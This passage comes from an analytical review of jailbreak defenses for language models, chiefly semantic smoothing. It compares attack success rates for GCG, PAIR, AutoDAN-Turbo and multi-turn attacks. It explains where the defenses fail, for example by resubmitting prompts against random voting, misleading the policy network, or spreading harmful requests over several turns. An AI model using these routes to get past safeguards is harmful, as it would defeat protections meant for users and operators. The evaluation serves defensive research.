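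- Self-screening (LLMFilter), which asks the protected model whether a text is harmful. The main text describes this as a check on the model's response, but the instruction in the appendix asks about the user's input.
- In-context defense, which puts two examples of refused requests in front of the prompt.

The next table lists attack success rates in percent for these defenses and for several versions of SemanticSmooth. The defenses in the last five rows all use ten copies and a vote.

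| Defense | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: PAIR | Vicuna: PromptRS | GPT-3.5: GCG | GPT-3.5: PAIR | GPT-3.5: PromptRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 53.3 | 76.0 | 85.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 1.3 | 15.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Self-screening | 5.3 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| In-context defense | 10.7 | 26.7 | 52.7 | 7.3 | 35.3 | 12.7 |
| Single paraphrase | 22.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 | 6.7 | 42.7 | 24.0 |
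| SmoothLLM, scattered characters | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 1.3 | 33.7 | 10.9 |
| Spell check | 16.7 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 13.7 | 34.0 | 20.7 |
| Paraphrase | 15.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 7.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 |
| Summarize | 5.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Uniform ensemble | 8.7 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 9.3 | 30.7 | 17.3 |
| Policy ensemble | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Erase-and-check stops the most attacks overall, including readable ones that its certificate doesn't cover. It accepts a prompt only if all 20 shortened versions look harmless, so it also rejects many legitimate questions.

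Ji and colleagues report that Summarize and the policy ensemble generally beat the other defenses, with erase-and-check as the only exception, but their tables show a few more. SmoothLLM let through a few fewer GCG attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5-turbo. On Llama-2, PAIR succeeded 14.7 percent of the time against self-screening and 17.3 percent against the in-context defense, compared with 27.3 percent against the policy ensemble. The in-context defense is only a fixed piece of text, yet on Vicuna it stopped as many PAIR attacks as voting over ten summaries did. Self-screening and the in-context defense aren't simply better, because they did much more damage to ordinary answers on Llama-2, but they show that a defense evidently doesn't need smoothing to block many replayed attacks.

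Hase and colleagues independently tested SmoothLLM by replaying JailbreakBench's ready-made attacks against Vicuna-13B, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 94 to 7 percent but PAIR's only from 84.1 to 65.8 percent. For a random-search attack of the PromptRS type, they cite JailbreakBench's own figure of 68 percent, down from 96. Their embedding-noise defense, RESTA, left PAIR at 50 or 30.4 percent, depending on the strength of the noise, and random search at 44 percent. These results agree with Ji and colleagues about which attacks character noise handles poorly. They also make it hard to accept the claim in Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that SmoothLLM is the state of the art against GCG, PAIR and random search. The claim appears in a chapter based on the SmoothLLM paper. Robey also coauthored the semantic smoothing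 paper, whose tables support the claim only for GCG, and only roughly.

### Does the vote matter, or the rewriting?

Running each transformation with one copy and then with ten would best separate the effect of the vote from that of the rewriting, but Ji and colleagues' tables don't report this. The closest comparison is between the single-paraphrase defense, which uses one paraphrase and no vote, and the version of SemanticSmooth that paraphrases all ten copies.

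On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 42.0 percent of the time against one paraphrase and 44.0 percent against ten with a vote. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the single paraphrase and Vicuna wrote the ten, so if GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrases better, that could hide a benefit from voting. The Llama-2 results suggest that the choice of rewriter can matter a lot. On Llama-2, PAIR succeeded 32.7 percent of the time against one paraphrase by GPT-3.5-turbo and 49.3 percent against ten by Llama-2, which had trouble following rewriting instructions.

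When the protected model is GPT-3.5-turbo, this problem mostly goes away because the same model writes the paraphrases for both defenses. The paraphrasing instructions still differ, but this is the cleanest comparison available.

| Attack on GPT-3.5-turbo | One paraphrase | Ten paraphrases and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| PAIR | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| PromptRS | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| DAN | 14.7% | 13.3% |
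| StrongREJECT | 5.3% | 6.7% |

The averages are 18.7 percent with one paraphrase and 18.3 percent with the vote, and chance could easily have produced each of the individual differences. In GPT-4's scores, however, the vote does better for PAIR on GPT-3.5-turbo (0.15, compared with 0.24 for one paraphrase), while the single paraphrase does better on Vicuna (0.25, compared with 0.44 for the vote).

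The vote should have helped a great deal if every PromptRS attack had a 24 percent chance of getting an answer from each paraphrase, independent of the other paraphrases. A majority of ten paraphrases would then get an answer only about 2 percent of the time, or 7 percent if ties counted as answers. The measured rate was 25.3 percent. Nearly every paraphrase of some attacks probably works and nearly every paraphrase of the others fails, so a vote can't change much.

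Part of this pattern may come from the sampling settings rather than the attacks. With top-p at 0.5, a model tends to produce very similar paraphrases each time, so ten of them may amount to one paraphrase repeated. Voting added little in this experiment, but it might add more with more varied sampling.

Changing the transformation has a much larger effect. With ten copies and a vote in every case, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna ranges from 26.7 percent with Summarize to 56.7 percent with spell check. With the uniform ensemble, which mixes all seven transformations, it is 46.7 percent. That is 20 points higher than with Summarize alone, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

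The uniform ensemble performs about as well as the average of its parts, although mixing transformations might have been expected to help, since an attack would have to survive several kinds of rewriting at once. On Vicuna, the seven single-transformation versions average 44.7 percent for PAIR and 46.9 percent for PromptRS, and the uniform ensemble scores 46.7 and 47.3 percent. Summarize and Format do best on these attacks, but they produce only two-sevenths of the copies, and the copies from the other five transformations usually outvote theirs.

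The policy ensemble does better because it mostly avoids the weak transformations when the prompt is an attack. Its advantage over always summarizing is small. On Vicuna, 33 of 150 PAIR attacks succeeded against the policy ensemble and 40 against Summarize. But the advantage is probably real, because the policy ensemble had the lower attack success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and attack, and tied in the other. The ensemble is mainly meant to avoid summarizing benign requests.

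The policy network was trained on GCG and PAIR prompts, which could inflate its results on those two attacks, but it also did well on the others. Compared with the uniform ensemble on Vicuna, it cut attack success rates from 47.3 to 28.7 percent for PromptRS, from 22.7 to 10.0 for DAN, and from 22.0 to 8.0 for StrongREJECT. So it learned more than how to recognize its training attacks. Still, these attacks resemble the ones it was trained on. PromptRS adds an optimized suffix, as GCG does, and DAN relies on role-play, as PAIR often does.

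The evidence is therefore fairly strong that, for these models, the transformation matters more than the vote. An operator might get most of the protection from a single good summary with a fraction of the computation, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. If summaries vary more from copy to copy than paraphrases do, relying on one summary would also be riskier than relying on one paraphrase, because there would be more errors for a vote to correct.

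### A rerun with a stronger attack

Lin and colleagues compared SemanticSmooth with their own method, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, along with GPT-3.5-turbo, and took harmful requests from AdvBench. Their attacks included GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects and combines persuasion strategies. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

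| Defense | PAIR: Vicuna | PAIR: Qwen2.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo: Vicuna | AutoDAN-Turbo: Llama-2 | AutoDAN-Turbo: Qwen2.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 32 | 80 | 31 | 60 | 64 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 | 24 | 52 | 24 | 53 | 56 |
| Erase-and-check | 6 | 6 | 37 | 14 | 34 | 40 |
| SemanticSmooth, uniform | 42 | 26 | 56 | 16 | 52 | 56 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 22 | 14 | 44 | 6 | 46 | 38 |
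| Disrupt-and-Rectify, uniform | 36 | 20 | 51 | 6 | 52 | 49 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 20 | 10 | 38 | 1 | 38 | 31 |

In the rerun of PAIR on Vicuna, the policy version of SemanticSmooth let through 22 percent of attacks, the same as in the original experiment, even though the model sizes and test requests differed. It did much worse against AutoDAN-Turbo, letting through 44 percent of attacks on Vicuna and 46 percent on Qwen2.5, where only 60 percent succeeded without a defense. The uniform version was about as weak as SmoothLLM on three of the four models. Even erase-and-check, which stopped nearly all PAIR attacks, let through more than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's on Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5-turbo. These prompts were replayed unchanged, so an attack can get past semantic smoothing without being adapted to it if its strategy is good enough.

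Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing let 38 percent through on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Lin and colleagues call its lead over SemanticSmooth significant, but they don't say how many requests they tested. The PAIR figures are all even, which suggests 50 requests, and the AutoDAN-Turbo figures are whole numbers, which suggests 100. If so, the two defenses differ by one request for PAIR on Vicuna, and the eight-point gap for AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5 is a little over one standard error. But the policy version of Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing had the lower rate in ten of eleven comparisons, including GCG, and tied in the other, so it probably has a small advantage, though the size is uncertain.

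To test what the repair stage contributes, Lin and colleagues removed it and fed the damaged prompts directly to the models. They did this only for GCG. The table's column for rewriting without damage comes from their main results for the policy version of SemanticSmooth.

| Model | No defense | Damage only | Rewriting only | Damage and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
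| Llama-2 | 49.4% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Repair helps, particularly on Qwen2.5, where damage alone stopped less than half of the otherwise successful attacks. But rewriting without damage comes within about two points of the full method on every model, so most of the repair stage's benefit against GCG is protection that semantic smoothing already provided.

A test on a readable attack would be more informative, since that is where the defenses still fail. The closest is Lin and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of damage. PAIR succeeded 50 to 60 percent of the time when the defense inserted, deleted or substituted words, and more often when it changed characters. They don't state whether repair was used. It probably wasn't, because the full method with uniformly chosen repairs let only 36 percent through on Vicuna, less than any of these. If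 so, repair matters considerably for PAIR too, although uniform semantic smoothing, which does no damage, let through 42 percent.

### Why replayed attacks are easy to disturb

An attack search keeps prompts that work in one exact wording on one model, so almost any change will make them less effective. Some prompts worked only by a narrow margin, or by luck in a single sampled response, and may fail the next time even if the defense removes nothing from them. In a transfer experiment, these failures count as successes for the defense.

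The spell-check results suggest that this effect is large. Spell check cut PAIR's success rate from 93.7 to 56.7 percent on Vicuna and from 76.0 to 34.0 percent on GPT-3.5-turbo, even though it leaves PAIR prompts almost unchanged. These reductions were about half as large as the policy ensemble's on Vicuna and 60 percent as large on GPT-3.5-turbo.

It isn't clear what caused this drop. The rewriting model might have refused to process some prompts, or made more changes than the instruction asked for. Small changes in punctuation might have broken a fragile attack. The vote could also have filtered out attacks that succeed only occasionally. Replaying each original prompt ten times and voting on the responses, without rewriting, would separate these possibilities. Ji and colleagues' tables include no such control, so the full drop can't be attributed to the removal of an attack's persuasive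 content.

An attacker who knew about the defense could also keep searching until a prompt survived the rewriting, but in a transfer experiment the search ended before the defense was added. A low success rate here means that the defense would catch old jailbreaks that people copy and paste. This is useful to an operator, since many users do that, but it doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to get past the defense.

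### Old models and missing results

Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5-turbo all date from 2023, and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Semantic smoothing depends on the protected model both to rewrite the prompt and to decide whether to refuse the rewrite. Newer models usually follow rewriting instructions better, which should produce cleaner summaries but also more faithful copies of an attacker's story. Their refusal training is also different. The defense could therefore work better or worse on current models than it did on these older ones.

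As of October 2026, there appear to be no published transfer-attack experiments with SemanticSmooth on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such a model might recognize a disguised request on its own, so the defense would help less. It might also reconstruct the original request from an odd summary.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit of six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It used 100 readable jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and didn't adapt them to any defense. Most of the models refused nearly all of the prompts without a defense, leaving almost nothing for semantic smoothing to improve. A useful transfer experiment on current models would first need attacks that work on them.

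## Attackers who know the defense, and independent audits

An attacker who gets a refusal can change the prompt and try again, so a test that adapts to refusals is stricter than one that replays old prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fair test should also assume an attacker who knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. Security researchers have long assumed the same when they test ciphers.

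An adaptive attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including reusing old prompts. A well-run adaptive attack should therefore succeed at least as often as a transfer attack on the same defended model. If it succeeds less often, the search was probably weak, and its success rate is poor evidence about the defense. Some published tests of semantic smoothing fail this check.

### The developers' own adaptive tests

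Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and PromptRS directly against each defense. The table shows attack success rates in percent, all of which are consistent with a set of 150 requests. The last five rows are versions of SemanticSmooth with ten copies.

| Defense | PAIR: Vicuna | PAIR: Llama-2 | PAIR: GPT-3.5 | PromptRS: Vicuna | PromptRS: Llama-2 | PromptRS: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 19.3 | 57.3 | 94.0 | 32.7 | 85.3 |
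| Erase-and-check | 28.7 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Self-screening | 44.7 | 6.0 | 43.3 | 50.7 | 16.7 | 41.3 |
| In-context defense | 60.0 | 7.3 | 35.3 | 68.0 | 22.0 | 18.7 |
| Single paraphrase | 65.3 | 12.0 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered characters | 48.7 | 6.0 | 39.3 | 37.3 | 15.3 | 24.0 |
| Spell check | 61.3 | 15.3 | 51.3 | 66.7 | 19.3 | 38.0 |
| Paraphrase | 67.3 | 10.7 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 26.7 |
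| Summarize | 41.3 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Uniform ensemble | 58.7 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 51.3 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| Policy ensemble | 36.0 | 2.7 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

Against the policy ensemble, PAIR still succeeded on more than a third of requests on Vicuna and more than a fifth on GPT-3.5-turbo. Ji and colleagues say in their introduction that new defenses should avoid being susceptible to adaptive attacks, but theirs clearly still is. They also state in the appendix that the policy ensemble was the most robust defense against PromptRS on Vicuna and Llama-2, but erase-and-check had a lower attack success rate in all six columns. The gaps are small, between 0.7 and 7.3 percentage points, and erase-and-check refuses many more harmless questions.

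Semantic smoothing holds up fairly well against adaptive attacks compared with simpler defenses. Self-screening and the in-context defense had looked competitive against replayed prompts, but when PAIR targeted them directly, its success rate rose from 9.3 to 43.3 percent against self-screening on GPT-3.5-turbo and from 26.7 to 60.0 percent against the in-context defense on Vicuna. Its success rate against semantic smoothing's policy ensemble rose much less, from 6.7 to 22.0 percent on GPT-3.5-turbo and from 22.0 to 36.0 percent on Vicuna. This is probably the best evidence for semantic smoothing from any adaptive test.

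The vote again seems to contribute little. Averaged over the six columns, attacks succeeded 34.7 percent of the time against a single paraphrase and 34.6 percent against ten paraphrases with a vote. The match is partly luck, because different models wrote the paraphrases for the two defenses in four of the columns. In the other two, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the paraphrases for both defenses, and the attack success rate was 4.6 points lower with the vote in each, a difference that could be due to chance.

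### How hard the attackers tried

In two of the six columns, the direct attack on the policy ensemble succeeded less often than replaying old prompts. For PromptRS on Vicuna, the direct attack succeeded on 22.7 percent of requests and replay on 28.7 percent, a difference that could be chance. For PAIR on Llama-2, the rates were 2.7 percent and 27.3 percent, which is too large a gap to be chance. PAIR was also much less successful on the undefended Llama-2 in this experiment than in the transfer experiment. Whatever the cause, the 2.7 percent isn't an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, because replaying old prompts takes no new work and succeeded about ten times as often.

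Ji and colleagues used the official implementations of both attacks and describe no changes to adapt them to the defense. For PAIR, they generated the jailbreaks with Vicuna-13B, a weak model for this task even by 2023 standards. Nasr and colleagues object to this practice of running a general-purpose attack on a modest budget without adjusting it to the defense.

Results from a rival group suggest that the strength of the attack matters a lot. When Wang and colleagues ran PAIR directly against Vicuna-13B to test back-translation, SmoothLLM stopped only 2 percent of attacks and a single paraphrase stopped 4 percent. In Ji and colleagues' table, SmoothLLM stopped about half and a single paraphrase about a third. PAIR did better against the defended Vicuna in Wang's paper than against the undefended Vicuna in Ji's. Differences in requests, scoring and model version may account for part of this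 gap, but it is too wide to treat an adaptive success rate as a fixed property of a defense.

Lin and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth alongside their own Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, again using adaptive PAIR. The figures for the policy versions are attack success rates in percent, with results for replayed prompts in parentheses.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
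| Erase-and-check | 12 (6) | 2 (2) | 6 (6) | 10 (8) |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 28 (22) | 4 (4) | 16 (14) | 22 (24) |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 22 (20) | 2 (2) | 12 (10) | 16 (12) |

Lin and colleagues' figure of 22 percent for SemanticSmooth on GPT-3.5-turbo matches Ji and colleagues' result. Their 28 percent on Vicuna is compatible with Ji and colleagues' 36 percent, given that Lin and colleagues probably used only 50 requests. If so, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing leads by only one to three requests per model.

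Direct access to the defended system barely helped PAIR here. It succeeded on at most three more requests than with replayed prompts, and on one fewer against SemanticSmooth on GPT-3.5-turbo. Lin and colleagues present the low success rates as evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, but a simpler explanation is that PAIR gets little useful information from a defended model's refusals. AutoDAN-Turbo did much better against the same version of SemanticSmooth, even though its prompts were only replayed. That would make it the natural attack to run adaptively, but the adaptive experiment includes only PAIR.

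### The argument from missing gradients

Both papers leave GCG out of their adaptive tests because it relies on gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would affect the model's chance of beginning a compliant answer. Gradients are calculated by working backward through the network, which requires every step from input to output to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the step's input produces a proportionate change in its output. Ji and colleagues write that none of the defenses they tested is differentiable. Lin and colleagues conclude that only attacks that work from a system's outputs can be adapted to their defense.

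The premise is mostly right. The rewriter picks words one at a time, partly at random, and the protected model sees only the finished text, so no gradient passes from the response back to the original prompt. The policy network is the exception, because it is an ordinary neural network that reads the original prompt directly. An attacker who misled it could push the defense toward its weakest transformations. If every copy got only a spell check, the defense would match the spell-check version in the table above, which PAIR beat on 61.3 percent of requests to Vicuna and PromptRS beat on 66.7 percent. Neither paper tests an attack on the policy network.

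But a defense that blocks gradients can still be easy to attack. Some defenses for image classifiers rounded off pixel values, and others put a random step in front of the classifier. Gradient attacks failed against them, and the developers took this for robustness. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, though, and attackers found them with approximate gradients or with searches that needed no gradients. Nasr and colleagues write that simple variants of known attacks have regularly broken image defenses published at leading conferences. They conclude that an evaluation is convincing only if it includes a strong adaptive attack.

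Approximate gradients may work less well here than on images, because they work best when the blocked step returns something close to its input, as rounding does. A paraphraser keeps the meaning but replaces most of the tokens, and GCG depends on exact tokens. GCG prompts replayed against the defense rarely work after rewriting, so a gradient attack on the full defense might well fail. It would also take a lot of computation. By default, GCG makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512), so if each query triggered ten rewrites and ten responses, one attack would take more than five million calls to the model.

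Attackers on language models, however, lose little when they can't use gradients. PAIR and PromptRS work without them. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching directly over text. In their attack on RPO, a defense that adds an optimized protective text to the prompt, a gradient method succeeded 96 percent of the time and a method without gradients 98 percent. The missing GCG test is therefore a smaller gap in the evidence than the lack of a test using a stronger search over readable prompts.

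### What stronger attackers did to other defenses

Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). They tuned existing types of attack to each defense, ran them with a lot of computing power, and also held a public competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

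Two defenses against prompt injection did far worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted material. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses. Competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

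Besides these two and RPO, the targets included Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which all retrain the model. None of these six is a smoothing defense, so their failure is evidence about semantic smoothing only by analogy. A vote over random rewrites gives an attacker noisier feedback than a fixed prompt does, which could slow a search. But most of the 12 defenses started from reported attack success rates near zero, whereas SemanticSmooth's own developers measured 36 percent on Vicuna with an unmodified attack. A well-funded search would very likely exceed that rate.

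Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defense can be beaten at all, deliberately setting aside how much effort the attack takes. They argue that a defense isn't real security if it can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of processors. An operator may still reasonably care about effort, because someone attacking a hosted chatbot has to send each attempt through an account, and thousands of failed requests about the same crime are easy to notice. That argument is much weaker for a model that people run on their own machines, where an attacker can test prompts in private.

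### Trying the same prompt again

Randomness also gives the attacker a cheap option that requires no skill. Suppose the defense wrongly accepts a particular prompt with probability p each time it arrives, and makes its random choices afresh each time. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, the probability of at least one success is 0.92. It passes 0.5 after 14 attempts. A defense that works 95 percent of the time on a given prompt is therefore close to useless on that prompt if the attacker can resubmit it freely.

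Using more copies can help a great deal when an attacker can try many times. If the single-copy refusal probability α is 0.8, a majority vote over five copies fails 5.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 50 attempts succeeds with probability 0.95. With 25 copies, the vote fails 0.04 percent of the time, and that probability falls to about 0.02. But α has to be well above one half. At α = 0.6, a vote over 25 copies still fails 15 percent of the time, and at least one of 50 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

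An attack success rate of 5 percent is an average over prompts, so it doesn't imply p = 0.05 for each prompt. If a few prompts account for all the successes, repeating the others doesn't help the attacker. Random decisions also make the adaptive results harder to interpret, because an attack search counts a prompt as a success after it works once, which may have been due to a lucky vote.

An operator could derive the random choices from the text of the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same copies and the same verdict. An attacker can get around this by changing one character, which produces a new set of choices. Fixed decisions also have a drawback for honest users, since a harmless question that is rejected once will be rejected every time. A limit on attempts per account is harder to evade, especially if it counts near-identical prompts together.

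### The August 2026 audit

The most detailed outside test of semantic smoothing is *Breaking the Assumptions*, by three researchers at Indian universities. It covers six defenses that work on a model's input. For each one, the researchers identify a condition that attacks must meet for the defense to work, predict what the data should look like if readable jailbreaks don't meet it, and measure the outcome. According to the paper, they fixed their predictions before inspecting the results.

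The researchers ran six open models on a single workstation: Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion), Phi-4 (14 billion), Granite 4.1 (30 billion), OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) and Qwen 3.6 (35 billion). They collected attacks from forums, code repositories, chat servers, datasets and academic papers, and added some of their own. The attacks include role-play and invented personas, hypothetical scenarios, reworded requests, altered openings, and requests split over several turns. Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier, labeled the responses, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

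Without a defense, four of the six models refused all 100 single-turn attacks. Only Phi-4 and Granite answered any, so nearly all of the audit's evidence about protection comes from those two. The table lists their attack success rates in percent.

| Defense | What has to be true of an attack | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24 | 56 |
| SmoothLLM | it depends on a short suffix that breaks when a few characters change | 38 | 49 |
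| Erase-and-check | deleting the end leaves a recognizable harmful request | 20 | 43 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | masking words and filling the gaps removes it | 36 | 28 |
| Semantic smoothing | rewriting the prompt with its meaning intact breaks it | 32 | 62.5 |
| Perplexity filter | its text looks statistically unusual | 11 | 52 |

Averaged over all six models, the attack success rate was higher with semantic smoothing than with any of the other defenses, at 16.0 percent compared with 13.3 percent for no defense. The audit doesn't report a significance test for this difference. A standard two-sample test on its counts (192 successes in 1,200 runs with smoothing and 80 in 600 with no defense) gives a p-value of about 0.14, so chance could easily explain the rise.

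With semantic smoothing, the attack success rate on Phi-4 and Granite together went from 40 to 47 percent. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change extends from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 16. The runs probably aren't fully independent, because the audit lists 200 runs per model for semantic smoothing but only 100 single-turn prompts. Allowing for that would widen the interval somewhat, but a large reduction still looks unlikely. In Ji and colleagues' experiments on Vicuna, the uniform ensemble roughly halved the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks, and the policy ensemble cut it by about three quarters.

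### How far to trust the audit

The results table in *Breaking the Assumptions* gives a reason to doubt the paper's claim that the defenses caused every rise above the baseline. As published, erase-and-check only decides whether to block a prompt, so it can't make a model answer something it would have refused. Yet with erase-and-check, DeepSeek-R1 went from answering none of the attacks to 11 percent of them. The perplexity filter can't add successes either, and its perplexity test was never triggered in 3,000 checks, but Gemma 4 went from 0 to 5 percent. Either the runs differed in some other way, perhaps in the models' random sampling, or the audit's versions of these defenses change the prompt the model receives. The increases of 8 and 6.5 points under semantic smoothing fall between these two unexplained increases.

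The erase-and-check results also seem inconsistent with the published rule, which rejects a prompt if even one shortened version is unsafe. In 283 records, every shortened version was unsafe, so all 283 prompts should have been blocked, but the audit counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defense missed.

It is also unclear which version of semantic smoothing the audit tested. According to the paper, the audit used each defense's default settings, but it made seven copies instead of Ji and colleagues' ten, and the paper has no mention of training a policy network. If the audit didn't use one, it tested something close to the uniform ensemble, which was much weaker than the version with a trained policy network in the developers' experiments. The audit therefore can't rule out that a trained policy network would have helped.

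The audit predicted that attack success under semantic smoothing would be "at or above baseline". This prediction also could not have failed on most of the models, because the baseline was zero on four of them. The audit's other prediction, that the copies of a prompt would nearly all agree, could more easily have failed, and the results matched it.

In the table, Self-Denoised Smoothing cut Granite's rate from 56 to 28 percent (p < 0.001), which counts against a sweeping version of the audit's argument that a faithful rewrite preserves the attack. The drop is twice the size of SmoothLLM's 14-point rise on Phi-4, which the audit calls the largest single-turn effect in the study. It happened on only one model, and Phi-4's rate rose 12 points under the same defense. Still, processing a readable attack and voting on the results can apparently do some good, so semantic smoothing's failure on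 these two models was not logically inevitable.

The audit has stronger support for its broader finding, that whether an attack succeeded depended far more on the model than on the defense. A resistant model with no defense was safer than Phi-4 or Granite with any of the defenses. Ji and colleagues also list as a limitation that their method's effectiveness depends on the model it protects. For an operator who can choose among models, this broader finding is probably the audit's most useful result.

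The single-turn tests missed a weakness in even the resistant models. When the researchers spread harmful requests over four turns, attacks succeeded in 42 percent of 6,000 conversations. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every harmful request in the single-turn tests, complied 76 percent of the time, while OLMo complied 5 percent of the time. A monitor that scored the growing conversation after each turn raised an alarm in 12 percent of the successful attacks. It relied on harmful turns looking more suspicious than ordinary ones, and they didn't. The audit didn't run semantic smoothing on these conversations, but smoothing would face the same difficulty, because if each turn looks harmless, its rewrites probably will too.

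### A larger benchmark with a better result

*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much more favorable conclusion. Its benchmark, PandaBench, covers 19 attacks, 9 defenses and 49 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 family. All the defenses lowered the average attack success rate. The paper singles out paraphrasing and semantic smoothing for "exceptional robustness" and reports that both kept success rates low even against sophisticated attacks.

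The attacks were prepared before the prompts reached the defense, so this is another test in which attackers did not adapt to it. Many of the attacks were also weak to begin with. The most successful, a random search, had an average success rate of 24 percent across the models, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered fewer than 3 percent of attacks without any defense. An attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the response the maximum score of 10. If a rewrite blurred the request and the model gave a vaguer harmful answer that scored 8 or 9, the defense would therefore be counted as successful.

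PandaBench's results also depend on its software, panda-guard, whose default settings differ from the published method. If the benchmark used those defaults, it tested something closer to a single rewrite than to SemanticSmooth's ten varied copies, which would help explain why semantic smoothing ranked beside plain paraphrasing. Panda-guard's phrase search can also mistake ordinary answers for refusals, which would lower the attack success rate but make the system less useful to honest users. Llama-3.1-8B did the rewriting for every model, whereas in the original method each model rewrites its own input. A separate rewriter with its own refusal training may refuse to rewrite a harmful request.

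Shen and colleagues also found that the choice of judge changes the results substantially. Measured attack success was much higher with a judge that checks for stock refusals than with judges based on language models. Agreement between the two types, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.07 and 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Breaking the Assumptions* used a guard classifier as its judge, so its percentages may not be directly comparable with PandaBench's.

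The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. PandaBench averages over many models and attacks, including optimized strings, which rewriting handles well. The audit tested only readable attacks, and only two of its models, Phi-4 and Granite, were vulnerable to them. Semantic smoothing could lower the average success rate across a broad collection of known jailbreaks and still do nothing against the readable ones that work on those two models. For an operator worried about determined attackers, the audit's prompts are the more relevant sample, though a small one.

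PandaBench also gives reason to doubt one of the defense's own transformations, Verb tense. PastTense, an attack that makes the same kind of change, had the third-highest average success rate in the benchmark, at 13 percent. When the defense puts a harmful request into the past tense, it may move the request toward a wording that some models are known to answer. In Ji and colleagues' adaptive tests, PAIR succeeded on 64.0 percent of Vicuna requests against the verb-tense version of the defense, only about 11 points lower than with no defense.

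## Effects on benign requests: worse answers and false refusals

Most chatbot users make harmless requests, so a defense affects honest users far more often than attackers. It can make the model answer a distorted request or refuse one it should have answered. Ji and colleagues show an example of each for the request for a poem about missed classes, which has to end with an exact line. The single-paraphrase defense changed that line to "Is it possible to receive a refund for the classes I didn't attend?", and Vicuna wrote a poem that ended with neither version. Erase-and-check classified the same request as harmful and refused it. A benchmark that counts correct answers gives both outcomes the same score, although a user can fix a wrong last line much more easily than a refusal.

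### What the benchmarks measure

Ji and colleagues use four tests of ordinary performance:

- InstFollow, also known as IFEval, has 541 requests with checkable requirements, such as writing only in lowercase. The score is the percentage of responses that meet every requirement in the prompt.
- AlpacaEval has 805 everyday instructions, of which they sampled 200. GPT-4 compares each response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.
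- OpenBookQA has 500 multiple-choice questions that require common knowledge and several steps of reasoning.
- PIQA, the physical-reasoning test, has two options per question. They used 500 questions.

None of these tests was designed to detect false refusals. A refusal usually lowers the score, but so does a bad answer, so a lower score doesn't show which one occurred. InstFollow doesn't check the quality of the content, so a refusal can even score well, for example if the only requirement is to stay under a word limit.

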